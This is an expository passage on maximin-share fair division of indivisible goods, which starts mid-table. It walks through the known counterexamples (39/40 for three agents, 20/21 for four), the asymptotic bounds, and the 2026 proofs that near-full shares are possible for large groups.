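| Row 3 | 11 (A, z) | 0 (B, y) | 21 (B, z) | 23 (C, x) |

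Each row adds up to 55, and so do the four numbers marked with each letter. No other four numbers in the grid add up to 55, so there are only three ways to split the grid into three groups of four with that sum: by rows, by the letters A, B and C, or by the letters x, y and z.

An agent's value for a good is 1,000,000, plus 1,000 times the good's number, plus a tiny correction. Agent 1's corrections are +3 for the good numbered 17 and −1 for each of the other three goods in row 1. Agents 2 and 3 have the same +3, but agent 2's −1s are on the other three A goods and agent 3's are on the other three x goods. Agent 1 can split the goods into three bundles by row, agent 2 by A, B and C, and agent 3 by x, y and z. Each agent's corrections cancel out within her own bundles, so each bundle is worth exactly 4,055,000 to her, which is her maximin share.

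The three parts of the value rule out allocations in turn:

- Three goods are worth little more than 3,000,000, so everyone needs four.
- If the numbers in someone's bundle add up to 54 or less, she has at most 4,054,003. So all three bundles must add up to 55, which leaves only the three even splits.
- In the split by rows, agents 2 and 3 both need row 1. It contains the good with the +3, while each of the other rows contains a good with a −1 for each of them. Whoever misses row 1 has at most 4,054,999.

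The other two splits fail in the same way, with two agents needing the bundle that contains the 17.

For n ≥ 4 agents, Kurokawa and colleagues use an n-by-n table of goods in which every row and column is worth 1, and no other division into n bundles makes each worth 1. At least two agents value the goods in the last column slightly less, except for the corner good, which they value enough more to keep the column's total at 1. Every row except the last is now worth less than 1 to them. At least two other agents have the same change in the last row, so every column except the last is worth less than 1 to them. If the goods are divided by rows, only the last row is worth at least 1 to the first group, so at least one of its members gets less than 1. Dividing by columns does the same to the second group.

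Ruling out every other even division requires goods with values of very different sizes. Gupta and Seetharaman give a table of such values for five agents that includes a good worth only 2⁻⁷⁵⁰ of a share. The loss proved with these instances is correspondingly small and shrinks exponentially as the number of agents grows.

### Three agents, nine goods and a loss of 1/40

Feige, Sapir and Tauber (2021), in *A tight negative example for MMS fair allocations*, found an instance with a much larger loss and values small enough to check by hand. Arrange nine goods in a square with rows {a, b, c}, {d, e, f} and {g, h, i}. The three agents are R, for rows, C, for columns, and U, for unbalanced:

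| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 16 | 23 | 26 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 19 | 9 |
| C | 1 | 16 | 22 | 26 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 20 | 9 |
| U | 1 | 15 | 23 | 25 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 20 | 9 |

The goods are worth 120 in total to each agent, so nobody's maximin share can exceed 40. Each agent has one division that reaches it:

| Division | Values for R | Values for C | Values for U |
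|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c}, {d, e, f}, {g, h, i} | 40, 40, 40 | 39, 39, 42 | 39, 39, 42 |
| {a, d, g}, {b, e, h}, {c, f, i} | 39, 39, 42 | 40, 40, 40 | 39, 39, 42 |
| {c, e, g}, {a, f, h, i}, {b, d} | 39, 39, 42 | 39, 39, 42 | 40, 40, 40 |

In each of these divisions, two agents accept only the last bundle, so one of them gets 39.

To rule out all other divisions, give each good the highest value that any of the three agents assigns to it:

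| a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 23 | 26 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 20 | 9 | 122 |

If everyone receives at least 40 by her own values, every bundle is worth at least 40 by these values. The total is 122, so no bundle can be worth more than 42.

**Some bundle has two goods.** The only pair worth between 40 and 42 is {b, d}, at 42, so the other two bundles must be worth exactly 40 each. Good c is worth 23, so the rest of its bundle must be worth 17, and the only goods that add up to 17 are e and g. This gives the division in the last row of the table, which fails.

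If no bundle has two goods, then each has exactly three, because no single good is worth 40. Good i is worth 9, so the other two goods in its bundle must together be worth between 31 and 33. Only {c, f} and {g, h} qualify, and both bring the bundle to 42. The other two bundles must then be worth exactly 40 each. The goods bundled with d must therefore be worth 14 together, which leaves only {a, g} and {e, f}. If i is with c and f, then d must be with a and g, which gives the division by columns. If i is with g and h, then d must be with e and f, which gives the division by rows. Both of these divisions fail.

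All values are whole numbers, so in every allocation somebody gets at most 39, which is 39/40 of her share. Everyone can get at least this fraction if R takes {a, b, c}, C takes {g, h, i} and U takes {d, e, f}, which gives them 40, 42 and 39 respectively.

### In what sense the 39/40 instance is tight

Feige and colleagues prove that 1/40 is the largest possible loss with three agents and nine goods. They also show that if all values are whole numbers and each agent's values add up to at most 119, some allocation of the nine goods always gives everyone the full share. The 1/40 limit doesn't rule out larger losses with more goods or more agents.

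The proof first limits what a counterexample can look like. When one agent divides the goods into three bundles, each of the other two accepts at least one of them, because her favorite is worth at least her average. If those two can accept different bundles, everyone is satisfied. So in a counterexample, the two must each accept only one bundle, and it must be the same one, as in every row of the table above.

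The agents also cannot all have MMS partitions made of three bundles of three goods. In a counterexample where they did, any two bundles from different agents' partitions would share exactly one good. In the ordered instance, the three bundles that contain the least valuable good, one from each agent's partition, would therefore cover seven goods and leave two spare. One agent could take her bundle as it is, the other two could each replace the least valuable good with a spare one, and everyone would have her full share.

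Similar arguments leave only two possible structures. In both, one agent needs the rows, another needs the columns, and the third needs a pair, a diagonal and a group of four. The structures differ in which diagonal the third agent needs.

For each structure, Feige and colleagues use a computer to choose the agents' 27 values. They scale the values so that in every allocation some agent falls at least one unit short of the full share b. They then look for the smallest b for which this is possible, because the loss as a fraction of the share is 1/b. The basic conditions on the values give only b ≥ 13. Extra conditions on the ranking of the goods and on particular allocations raise this to 16 and then 19. Finally, they add yes-or-no variables, for example for which of two goods ranks higher or which of two agents falls short in a given allocation, and the computer finds no counterexample with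 b below 40.

### Four agents, eleven goods and a loss of 1/21

Ezra and Garbuz (2026), in *Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations*, presented an instance with a loss almost twice as large. It has four agents but only two different valuations:

| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i | j | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | 1 | 17 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 18 |
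| Agents 3 and 4 | 1 | 14 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 19 |

Both rows add up to 84, so no share can exceed 21, and both kinds of agent can reach it:

| Division | Agents 1 and 2 | Agents 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c}, {d, e, f}, {g, h, i}, {j, k} | 21, 21, 21, 21 | 20, 20, 20, 24 |
| {d, g, j}, {a, e, k}, {c, f, i}, {b, h} | 20, 20, 20, 24 | 21, 21, 21, 21 |

Agents 3 and 4 both need {j, k} in the first division, and agents 1 and 2 both need {b, h} in the second.

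For all other allocations, Ezra and Garbuz rely on a short program. It computes the lowest value any agent receives in each of the 4¹¹ = 4,194,304 ways to hand out the goods. The highest of these values is 20, so no procedure can guarantee more than 20/21 of the full share, about 0.952, in every instance. Eleven is the smallest number of goods for which four agents can be denied full shares, since Hummel proved that ten always allow them. Ezra and Garbuz used ChatGPT to explore constructions and to help write the search and checking code.

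So few allocations come close because the goods can be worth only slightly more to their owners than the four shares combined. Only b, f and g are worth more to agents 1 and 2 than to agents 3 and 4, by 3, 1 and 1 respectively. If every good goes to an agent who values it most, the four bundles are worth 84 + 5 = 89 to their owners in total. The four shares of 21 add up to 84, so the bundles can exceed them by at most 5 in total.

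This rules out, for example, any allocation in which agent 1 gets k and agent 3 gets b. The four bundles are then worth at most 85 in total, and the four shares of 21 add up to 84, so the agents can exceed their shares by at most 1 combined. Agent 1 values k at 18, so she needs at least 3 more. Goods c and j are each worth exactly 3 to her but 5 to agents 3 and 4, so giving her either one brings the total below 84. Goods a and e together add only 2. Any other good adds at least 7, which puts her at least 4 above her share.

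### Many agents: from 1/n⁴ to 1/(log n)²

The instance with four agents limits any single fraction guaranteed for every number of agents. It doesn't show that a large group must ever fall as far short of the full share, which would require separate instances. For example, suppose a fifth agent joins with the same valuation as agents 1 and 2, together with a new good worth 21 to everyone. If agent 3 takes the new good, all but one of the remaining agents have the same valuation, so everyone can have the full share.

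**A loss of 1/n⁴.** Feige and colleagues keep the contest between rows and columns, but they allow the table to have other even divisions. For four agents, it looks like this, with a dash where there is no good:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | – | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 6 | 4 | – | 7 |
| Row 3 | 6 | – | 4 | 7 |
| Row 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Every row and column adds up to 17, so multiplying every number by 4 makes each add up to 68. Two row agents use these new values, except that they value each of the first three goods in the last row at 1 less and the corner good at 3 more, so their last row is 19, 19, 19, 11. Two column agents make the same changes in the last column, which becomes 3, 27, 27, 11. The row agents can still divide the goods by row into four bundles worth 68 each, and the column agents can do so by column, so everyone's share is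 68.

If the original numbers in a bundle add up to 16 or less, it is worth at most 4 · 16 + 3 = 67 to anyone. So every bundle must add up to 17. This is an odd number, so each bundle needs an odd number of the six odd goods, which are the three 5s, the two 7s and the 1. One bundle must therefore have three of them and the others one each. There are three possibilities:

- The three odd goods are all 5s. The bundle also needs the corner good, worth 2, to reach 17. Each bundle then has exactly one good from the last column. At least one column agent has a good from that column other than the corner, and so has only 67.
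- The three odd goods are 1, 7 and 7. By the same argument, each bundle has one good from the last row, and a row agent has only 67.
- The three odd goods come from both the last row and the last column. If the corner good is not with them, the bundle is worth at most 67 to any agent. If it is, the bundle must be 5, 5, 1, 2 and 4. Each 8 then needs a 4 and a 5 to reach 17, but only one of each remains.

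At least one agent therefore loses at least 1/68 of her share. The same design works for larger tables, where the share is n²(n − 2)² + n. For six or more agents, Feige and colleagues reduce the number of goods by using a smaller table and adding goods that are each worth a full share. The table is just large enough that at least two row agents and two column agents always remain after other agents take the added goods. For every n ≥ 4, some agent loses at least 1/n⁴ of her share.

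**A loss of order 1/(log n)².** Ezra and Garbuz replace the two kinds of agent with n different ones, designed so that any two conflict. Each agent has her own codeword, a string of k bits, half zeros and half ones, where k = 8⌈log₂ n⌉. Any two codewords differ in at least k/4 places. The number of such codewords grows exponentially with k, so a length of order log n is enough for n agents.

Each agent has k of the labels from 0 to 2k − 1, one from each of the pairs {0, 1}, {2, 3} and so on. A zero in the agent's codeword means the lower label of the corresponding pair, and a one means the higher. For example, 0110 gives the labels 0, 3, 5 and 6, and 1100 gives 1, 3, 4 and 6. These two strings differ in two places, so each agent has two labels that the other lacks.

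An agent's value for a good is three times a weight that is the same for everyone, plus a small correction:

| Good | How many | Weight | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xⱼ | 2k | xⱼ | −1 if j is not her label |
| Yⱼ | 2k | H − xⱼ | +1 if j is her label |
| G | k | H | −1 |
| Zⱼ | 2k | T − H | +1 |
| P | 1 | T − U | 0 |
| Q | 1 | T − (kH − U) | −k |
| D | n − 2k − 2 | T | 0 |

Here xⱼ = k(6k + j), H = 17k² and T = 68k³. U is the total weight of the X goods with an agent's own labels. It is the same for all agents because their codewords have the same number of ones.

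Every agent can make n bundles of weight T whose corrections cancel. She bundles P with the X goods that have her labels, and Q with the Y goods that have her labels. For each of her labels j, she bundles Zⱼ with a G good. For every other label j, she bundles Zⱼ with Xⱼ and Yⱼ. Each D good is a bundle by itself. Her share is therefore 3T, or 204k³.

Now suppose that some allocation leaves nobody more than k/24 below her share:

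1. All weights are multiples of k, so a bundle below weight T loses at least 3k in value, and corrections can return at most k + 1. Every bundle must therefore weigh exactly T. It contains exactly one Z, P, Q or D good. Each Z good is with either one G good or a matching pair Xⱼ and Yⱼ.
2. The agent with Q starts with a correction of −k. To make up for it, she needs all but at most k/24 of the Y goods with her labels.
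3. When Yⱼ is with Q, Xⱼ has no partner and cannot go with a Z good, so it must go with P or Q. The Y goods already take up almost all the weight that fits with Q. So for all but at most 3k/24 of her labels, the X good is with P.
4. The agent with P loses 1 for every X good whose label is not hers. Very few Y goods are left to make up for this: at least k of the pairs are with Z goods, and the agent with Q has nearly all the other Y goods. So at most 2k/24 of the X goods with P can have labels that are not hers.

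The agent with P therefore lacks at most 5k/24 of the labels of the agent with Q. But their codewords differ in at least k/4 = 6k/24 places, so she must lack at least 6k/24 of those labels. Each agent needs a different codeword because the arbitrator may give P and Q to any two agents.

In every allocation, some agent therefore loses more than k/24 out of a share worth 204k³, or more than 1/(4,896k²) of her share. This loss is greater than 1/(400,000 (log₂ n)²), and the proof covers every n ≥ 65,536. When n = 65,536, k is 128 and the loss is about one part in 80 million, while 1/n⁴ is about one part in 18 billion billion. The instance has only n + 5k goods, and Feige (2026) proved in *On MMS allocations with few items* that a surplus of goods over agents of order log n is unavoidable. Feige and Grinberg (2026) proved in *Approximate MMS allocations for large number of agents* that the worst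 loss tends to zero as n grows.

### Limits on allocations, on methods and on computation

The bounds of 39/40 and 20/21 concern which allocations exist, so no procedure can get around them, however clever or slow. By contrast, the instance that Akrami and colleagues used against the paired bags limits only one class of procedures, which *Improving Approximation Guarantees for Maximin Share* (2023) describes as natural.

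Limits on computation concern the time needed to find or check something that may well exist. They don't always prevent a guarantee. For example, Huang and Zhou reach 7/9 in polynomial time without computing the shares.

| Limit on | Example | What it rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocations | Four agents with a share of 21 | Any guarantee above 20/21 | A guarantee between 7/9 and 20/21 |
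| One method | Identical agents and paired bags | More than 3/4 + 3/(8n − 4) from those bags | A higher guarantee from other bags |
| Computation | Deciding whether everyone can have the full share | A fast method for every instance, unless P = NP | A fast method for a fixed fraction such as 7/9 |

Instances in which no allocation gives everyone the full share also help to prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether such an allocation exists. In one of their proofs, Gupta and Seetharaman take the table of Kurokawa and colleagues for five agents and add goods that represent a list of whole numbers with sum 2T. Two agents place no value on the added goods, and both can get the full share only if the allocation divides the table by rows. The other three value the last row at more than a full share and every other row at T less than a full share. Only one of them can have the last row, so at least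 two need added goods worth T each. Everyone can therefore have the full share exactly when the list splits into two groups with equal sums, and deciding whether a list splits this way is NP-hard.

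## How the best possible fraction depends on the numbers of agents and goods

Let αₙ be the largest fraction of the maximin share that can be guaranteed to every agent in every instance with n agents, whatever the number of goods. Cut and choose gives α₂ = 1. For every n ≥ 3, some instances have no allocation that gives every agent a full share, so αₙ < 1. Two proofs from November 2026 show that αₙ still approaches 1 as n grows.

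| Agents | Fraction always possible | No higher fraction than |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 11/12 ≈ 0.917 | 39/40 = 0.975 |
| 4 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 20/21 ≈ 0.952 |
| 5 | 7/9 ≈ 0.778 | 1 − 1/5⁴ ≈ 0.998 |
| Any number | 7/9 ≈ 0.778 | 20/21 ≈ 0.952 |

The last row concerns a single fraction that works for any number of agents. Its upper limit of 20/21 comes from the instance with four agents, so that limit doesn't apply to α₅.

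### Three and four agents

For three agents, Amanatidis and colleagues list guarantees of 3/4, 7/8 and 8/9. Feige and Norkin (2022) then reached 11/12 in *Improved maximin fair allocation of indivisible items to three agents*. In their result, the arbitrator can name one agent in advance who gets her full proportional share, as the agent who picks first does in cut and choose. The other two still get at least 11/12 of their maximin shares.

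Suppose the arbitrator lets agent 3 pick first from three finished bundles. Her favourite is worth at least a third of all the goods to her. Whichever bundle she takes, agents 1 and 2 can each get one they accept if each accepts at least two of the three bundles and together they accept all three. Each then still accepts at least one of the two bundles left. They can't both accept only the same one, because then neither would accept the other bundle. Such bundles don't always exist if agents 1 and 2 insist on their full maximin shares, but a lower threshold makes more bundles acceptable.

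Feige and Norkin also found instances with three agents in which, if a designated agent must get her proportional share, the most that every agent can get is 11/12 of her maximin share. An algorithm with a higher guarantee for three agents therefore cannot also ensure that a designated agent gets her proportional share.

The guarantee of 4/5 for four agents comes from *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods*. Its main lemma applies once no more agents can leave by a valid reduction. Any agent can then take any division of the goods into four bundles, pick three of them, and redivide their goods into three bundles that she values at 4/5 or more each, leaving the fourth for someone else. In the hardest case, she accepts only two of the four bundles. She first tries to move goods she can spare from those two to the better of the other two.

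### When there are few goods

If a counterexample with n agents exists for some number of goods, one exists for every larger number, since the extra goods can be worth nothing. Each n therefore has a threshold number of goods up to which every agent can always get their full maximin share. Feige and colleagues proved that this threshold is at least n + 5, and Hummel raised the bound to n + 6 for every n other than 3.

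| Agents | Full shares always possible up to | Full shares can fail from |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 goods | 9 goods |
| 4 | 10 goods | 11 goods |
| 5 | 11 goods | 18 goods |
| Large n | About n + 1.088 · log₂ n goods | n + 40⌈log₂ n⌉ goods |

With so few goods, most are worth a full share on their own. Suppose there are n + c goods. If an agent's share is positive, none of the n bundles in her MMS partition is empty. At least n − c of them must then consist of a single good, or the partition would need more than n + c goods. In an ordered instance, each of the n − c best goods is therefore worth a full share to everyone. The arbitrator can give one to each of any n − c agents, which leaves c agents and 2c goods. With n + 2 goods, for example, two agents and four goods are left, and cut and choose gives both agents a full share.

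The arbitrator can also choose which c agents stay until the end, which helps a great deal when the group is large. Hummel proved that n agents can always receive their full shares from n + c goods if n is at least 0.6597ᶜ · c!. This threshold is about 275 agents for seven extra goods and about 57,000 for ten.

A simplified version of an argument by Feige shows where the logarithm in the table comes from. Every agent can divide the last 2c goods into c bundles, each worth at least her full share, because removing one good along with one agent never lowers the share of anyone who remains. (An agent whose share is zero accepts anything.) A bundle is popular if at least c agents have it in their divisions. If some agent's c bundles are all popular, the arbitrator can give each one to a different agent who has it in her division, and the other n − c agents take the single goods.

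Otherwise every agent has an unpopular bundle in her division. Fewer than c agents share any one unpopular bundle, and 2c goods form only 4ᶜ bundles, so there are fewer than c · 4ᶜ agents. Full shares are therefore always possible when n is at least c · 4ᶜ, which allows roughly ½ · log₂ n extra goods. Feige's sharper count raises this to 1.088 · log₂ n for large n.

Ezra and Garbuz's instances for large groups have 40⌈log₂ n⌉ extra goods. So the threshold is n plus some multiple of log n, although the two known multiples differ by a factor of almost 37.

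Beyond this threshold, someone may have to get less than a full share, but the shortfall may be small. Feige and Grinberg (2026), in *Almost-MMS allocations with small agent redundancy*, proved that large groups can get as close to full shares as desired if there are at most 1.9n goods, for example. By the earlier count, at least n/10 of the goods are then worth a full share on their own. The arbitrator has to satisfy only nine tenths of the agents with the other goods and can pick agents whose tastes are compatible.

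### Every large group can come close to full shares

Feige and Grinberg conjectured that the limit on the number of goods was unnecessary, but wrote that they had no strong beliefs either way. Later that month, they and Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved the conjecture independently. Lin, Liu and colleagues used GPT-6.2 to assist with the mathematical analysis in their paper, *(1 − ε)-MMS Allocations*. They told Feige of their proof on 23 November and learned that he and Grinberg had one too. The two groups agreed to submit their papers the next day without exchanging manuscripts.

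For every ε > 0, every instance with enough agents has a (1 − ε)-MMS allocation, whatever the number of goods. The number of agents needed depends only on ε.

Lin and colleagues first sort and normalise the values. They also merge the least valuable goods into parcels until the number of goods is at most a fixed multiple of n. Each step loses an arbitrarily small part of a share. Suppose the arbitrator then wants to give everyone 0.98 of a share.

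Each agent lists bundles that she values at 0.99 or more and spreads a total weight of 1 over them. A weight of 1/4 on a bundle stands for a quarter of each good in it. A solution always exists, because every agent can put a weight of 1/n on each of the n bundles in her MMS partition. She then uses 1/n of every good, so the n agents together use each good exactly once. The task is to turn these fractions into one whole bundle for each agent.

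In an ordered instance, an agent is never worse off if a better-ranked good replaces one in her bundle. We can therefore treat good 5 in a bundle as a request for any one of the goods 1 to 5, with 5 as its deadline. By Hall's theorem on matchings, the arbitrator can fill a set of whole requests with different goods exactly when, for every j, at most j of the requests have a deadline of j or earlier.

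Suppose three agents want the bundles {1, 6}, {3, 4} and {3, 5}. Two of them want good 3, but the deadlines are 1, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which satisfy Hall's condition. The arbitrator assigns goods 1 to 6 to the requests in order of deadline. The agents get {1, 6}, {2, 4} and {3, 5}, and each bundle is at least as good for its agent as the one she wanted. If two agents had wanted good 1, no such exchange could have helped.

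The demand on the first j goods is the total weight of the requests with a deadline of j or earlier. Lin and colleagues choose the agents' weights so that this demand is at most λ · j for every j, with λ as small as possible. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Equal weights show that λ is at most 1. The slack is n(1 − λ), which roughly measures how many agents' worth of goods the solution leaves unused.

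If every good is worth 0.01 to everyone, an agent's MMS bundle has 100 goods, but a candidate bundle needs only 99, so λ is 0.99 and the slack is n/100. If every good is worth 1/2 to everyone, a candidate bundle needs two goods, the same number as in an MMS bundle, so λ is 1 and there is no slack. The proof treats these two cases separately.

### Large slack: rounding, then bag filling

The solution of the linear program may still split an agent's weight among several bundles. A linear program always has a best solution in which the number of constraints that hold exactly limits the number of split weights. However, there is a constraint for every j, which allows too many split weights.

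Lin and colleagues adapt a rounding method from Feige and Grinberg. In each round, the procedure lowers every split weight slightly, which frees some room among the first j goods for every j that these weights affect. It then solves a linear program that limits demand only at selected positions in the ranking. The positions are close enough together that the freed room absorbs any extra demand between them. Each round at least halves the number of split weights. After at most 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 rounds and a final clean-up, each agent has either one whole bundle or none, and at most

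R = 768 · ⌈log₂ n⌉²

agents have none. For a billion agents, R is 691,200.

The slack leaves goods free for these agents. When λ is 0.9, for example, the arbitrator sorts the requests by deadline and fills them with goods 2 to 10, 12 to 20, 22 to 30 and so on. Every request is filled by its deadline, because at most 0.9j requests have deadlines at or before any position j. Goods 1, 11, 21 and so on stay free. Each is worth at least as much as any of the nine goods after it, so the free goods are worth at least a tenth of the total to every agent.

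For any λ, the free goods are worth at least the slack. The agents without a bundle share these goods by bag filling. No good is worth more than 1 to anyone, so a finished bag is worth less than 0.99 + 1 < 2 to each agent still waiting. If the slack is at least 2R, there are enough free goods to give everyone a bag worth at least 0.99 to her.

### Small slack: almost everyone depends on the same large goods

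When the slack is below 2R, the proof uses linear-programming duality to assign a weight to each good. The weights never increase down the ranking, and they sum to n, so an agent's MMS bundles have an average weight of 1. An agent's shortfall is the amount by which her lightest candidate bundle weighs less than 1. The shortfalls of all agents sum to exactly the slack, so when the slack is this small, very few agents can have more than a tiny shortfall.

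An agent's list also includes MMS bundles with some small goods removed, provided the removed goods are together worth at most 0.01 to her. Such a reduced bundle must cost almost as much as the full one, so the removed goods cost almost nothing. Her list also includes runs of consecutive goods whose total value to her just reaches 0.99, and these too must cost nearly 1. The cheap goods at the bottom of the ranking can therefore contain only a few such runs, so they are worth little to her.

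The ranking therefore splits at the same place for all but a vanishing fraction of the agents. Lin and colleagues call the agents who share this split ordinary. Each good above the split is worth more than 0.01 to every ordinary agent, so each of that agent's MMS bundles contains fewer than 100 such goods. The goods below the split are together worth at most a constant multiple of (log n)⁴ to an ordinary agent, who values all the goods together at n.

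Few goods per bundle make it possible to group similar agents together:

1. Round each ordinary agent's values above the split down to multiples of 0.0001. A bundle loses less than 100 · 0.0001 = 0.01. As we go down the ranking, her rounded value now drops at most 10,000 times.
2. Cut the goods above the split into intervals, so that only about a tenth of the ordinary agents have a drop inside any one interval. The number of intervals does not depend on n. For an agent without a drop, all the goods in an interval are interchangeable.
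3. Put two agents in the same group if their rounded values agree at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and at the last position, in every interval. There are far fewer groups than agents when n is large enough.
4. Choose one representative for each group and use bundles from her MMS partition for all its members.

Suppose the representative's bundle contains the 13th good in an interval where her value drops. Another member may value that good less, but they agree on the value of the 8th good, which is worth at least as much to the representative as the 13th. So the arbitrator replaces the 13th good with a request for one of the first eight in the interval. Moving deadlines earlier like this can at most double the demand for the early positions. Only about a tenth of the demand needs such deadlines, so these requests take up less than a quarter of the first b positions for any b. If a representative's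 value doesn't drop in the interval, any good in it can fill her requests.

The arbitrator now has to choose whole bundles that together require exactly as many goods from each interval as the interval contains. Another rounding step nearly achieves this, and the arbitrator corrects the remaining differences using a few bundles from a single reference agent. Those bundles go to agents very similar to her, whom the arbitrator has set aside for this purpose.

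The remaining agents, who belong to no group, include everyone who isn't ordinary. Some get enough from the goods below the split, and the rest must value the goods above it at almost n. Each group has slightly more bundles than members, and the goods in its bundles are spread almost evenly across the whole ranking above the split. The bundles are therefore worth nearly 1 on average to an agent of the second kind, and she takes her favourite among those still available in a group with a surplus. Every agent ends up with at least 0.98 of her maximin share.

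For any fixed ε, the procedure runs in polynomial time. Lin and colleagues also give a version in which the agents only say which of two bundles they prefer.

### Exchanging blocks of bundles

Feige and Grinberg also divide the problem into a case with many valuable small goods and a case with few, but they combine the agents' partitions differently. Here is their idea for two kinds of agent, U and V, and four types of good:

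| | A | B | C | D | Share | Bundles in her MMS partition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind U | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 7 | {A, D} and {B, C} |
| Kind V | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | {A} and {B, C, D} |

Suppose there are 100 agents and 50 goods of each type, and 31 of the agents are of kind V. The arbitrator starts with 50 bundles {A, D} and 50 bundles {B, C}, which suit the agents of kind U. He can rearrange one bundle of each sort into {A} and {B, C, D}, which suit two agents of kind V. Doing this fifteen times satisfies 30 of them. The last agent of kind V takes a bundle {A, D}, which is worth 8 to her, and the 69 agents of kind U take the remaining 69 bundles.

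A block is a set of bundles from one agent's partition. Feige and Grinberg define a block matching as a way to split two agents' partitions into blocks and pair the blocks so that each pair has equal numbers of bundles and of goods of each type. They prove that if the number of types and the number of goods per bundle are bounded, any two partitions have a block matching whose blocks stay below a fixed size, however many agents there are. The exchanges can then satisfy all but a bounded number of the agents of kind V. In a large group, enough of the remaining bundles suit the few agents left.

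With more than two kinds of agent, a linear program determines which blocks to exchange. In real instances, every good may also be of a different type, so the proof divides the ranking into a limited number of intervals and treats the goods in each as nearly interchangeable.

### Why the theorem says little about ordinary groups

Lin and colleagues also bound how quickly the unavoidable loss shrinks:

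1 − αₙ = O((log log n / log n)^(1/8)).

The O notation omits a constant factor. Even if that factor were 1, the bound would allow a loss of more than 0.8 of a share when there are a million agents. It would improve on the 7/9 guarantee only when the number of agents has more than a million digits.

The main obstacle is the number of groups in the small-slack case. With steps of 0.0001, Lin and colleagues' bounds allow about 120,000 intervals with up to 10,001 different values in each. The bound on the number of groups is then roughly log n raised to the power of 1.2 billion, and the proof works only if this is much smaller than √n. The other case also requires many agents (more than 614,400), because the slack must reach 2R and is always less than n.

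These numbers come from the proof and may be far from the true values. The instances of Ezra and Garbuz show that the worst loss is at least of order 1/(log n)², but the actual rate could still lie anywhere in a wide range. For a group the size of a family or a town, the 7/9 guarantee remains far more useful than the limit.

### Shares for more than n bundles

Another way to relax the benchmark is to keep the full share but compute it for more bundles than there are agents. An agent's share for d bundles is the maximin share she would have if there were d agents instead of n. Budish originally proposed d = n + 1.

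How much this lowers the benchmark depends on the goods. If ten agents divide 1,000 goods worth 1 each, the share is 100 for ten bundles and 90 for eleven. If they divide only ten such goods, the share is 1 for ten bundles but 0 for eleven, because one bundle must be empty. Ezra and Garbuz (2026) point out in *Fair Share Allocations for Almost All Agents* that a guarantee for n + 1 bundles therefore doesn't imply any positive fraction of the usual share.

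Elad Aigner-Horev and Erel Segal-Halevi showed that n agents can all get their maximin shares if each share is computed by dividing the goods into 2n − 2 bundles. Later proofs lowered this number to ⌊3n/2⌋ and then to 4⌈n/3⌉. For 100 agents, the three numbers are 198, 150 and 136. For four agents, Schwerdtfeger (2026) proved in *1-out-of-5 Maximin-Share Allocations Always Exist for Four Agents* that five bundles are enough. Five is the smallest number that always works, since such an allocation may not exist with four.

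All the general bounds still required extra bundles in proportion to n. Ezra and Garbuz brought the number down to d = n + O(√(n log n)), and Feige and Grinberg then showed that

d = n + O(log² n)

is enough. They use the rounding method that Lin and colleagues later adapted.

This result also has consequences for the usual share. Suppose that 950 agents can always have their shares for 1,000 bundles. With 1,000 agents, the usual share is the share for 1,000 bundles, so the arbitrator can leave out any 50 agents and give the other 950 their full shares. Similarly, the bound of Feige and Grinberg means that all but O(log² n) of n agents can have their full shares, and the arbitrator can choose the exceptions in advance.

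The agents he leaves out may get nothing, so this doesn't show that αₙ tends to 1. Ezra and Garbuz spread the risk with a lottery over allocations. It gives every agent at least her proportional share on average, and each agent has a probability of at least

1 − O((log n / n)^(1/3))

of receiving her full maximin share. In an unlucky outcome, however, an agent may still fall far below it.

### The worst case has a finite number of agents

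Let α* be the largest fraction that works for every number of agents, which is the greatest lower bound of all the αₙ. Before November 2026, nobody could rule out that the αₙ only approached α* as the number of agents grew, without ever reaching it. The two proofs show that αₙ equals α* for some number of agents n.

We know that α₄ is at most 20/21. Since αₙ tends to 1, only finitely many of the values αₙ are 20/21 or less. The smallest of these is the smallest of all the αₙ, so it equals α*. The best possible fraction is therefore exactly α* for some number of agents.

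This doesn't reduce the problem to a practical search. If the hidden constant in Lin and colleagues' rate were 1, N would have more than 400 billion digits. Even for a fixed number of agents, αₙ covers instances with any number of goods, so the argument doesn't show that any single instance attains the worst fraction.
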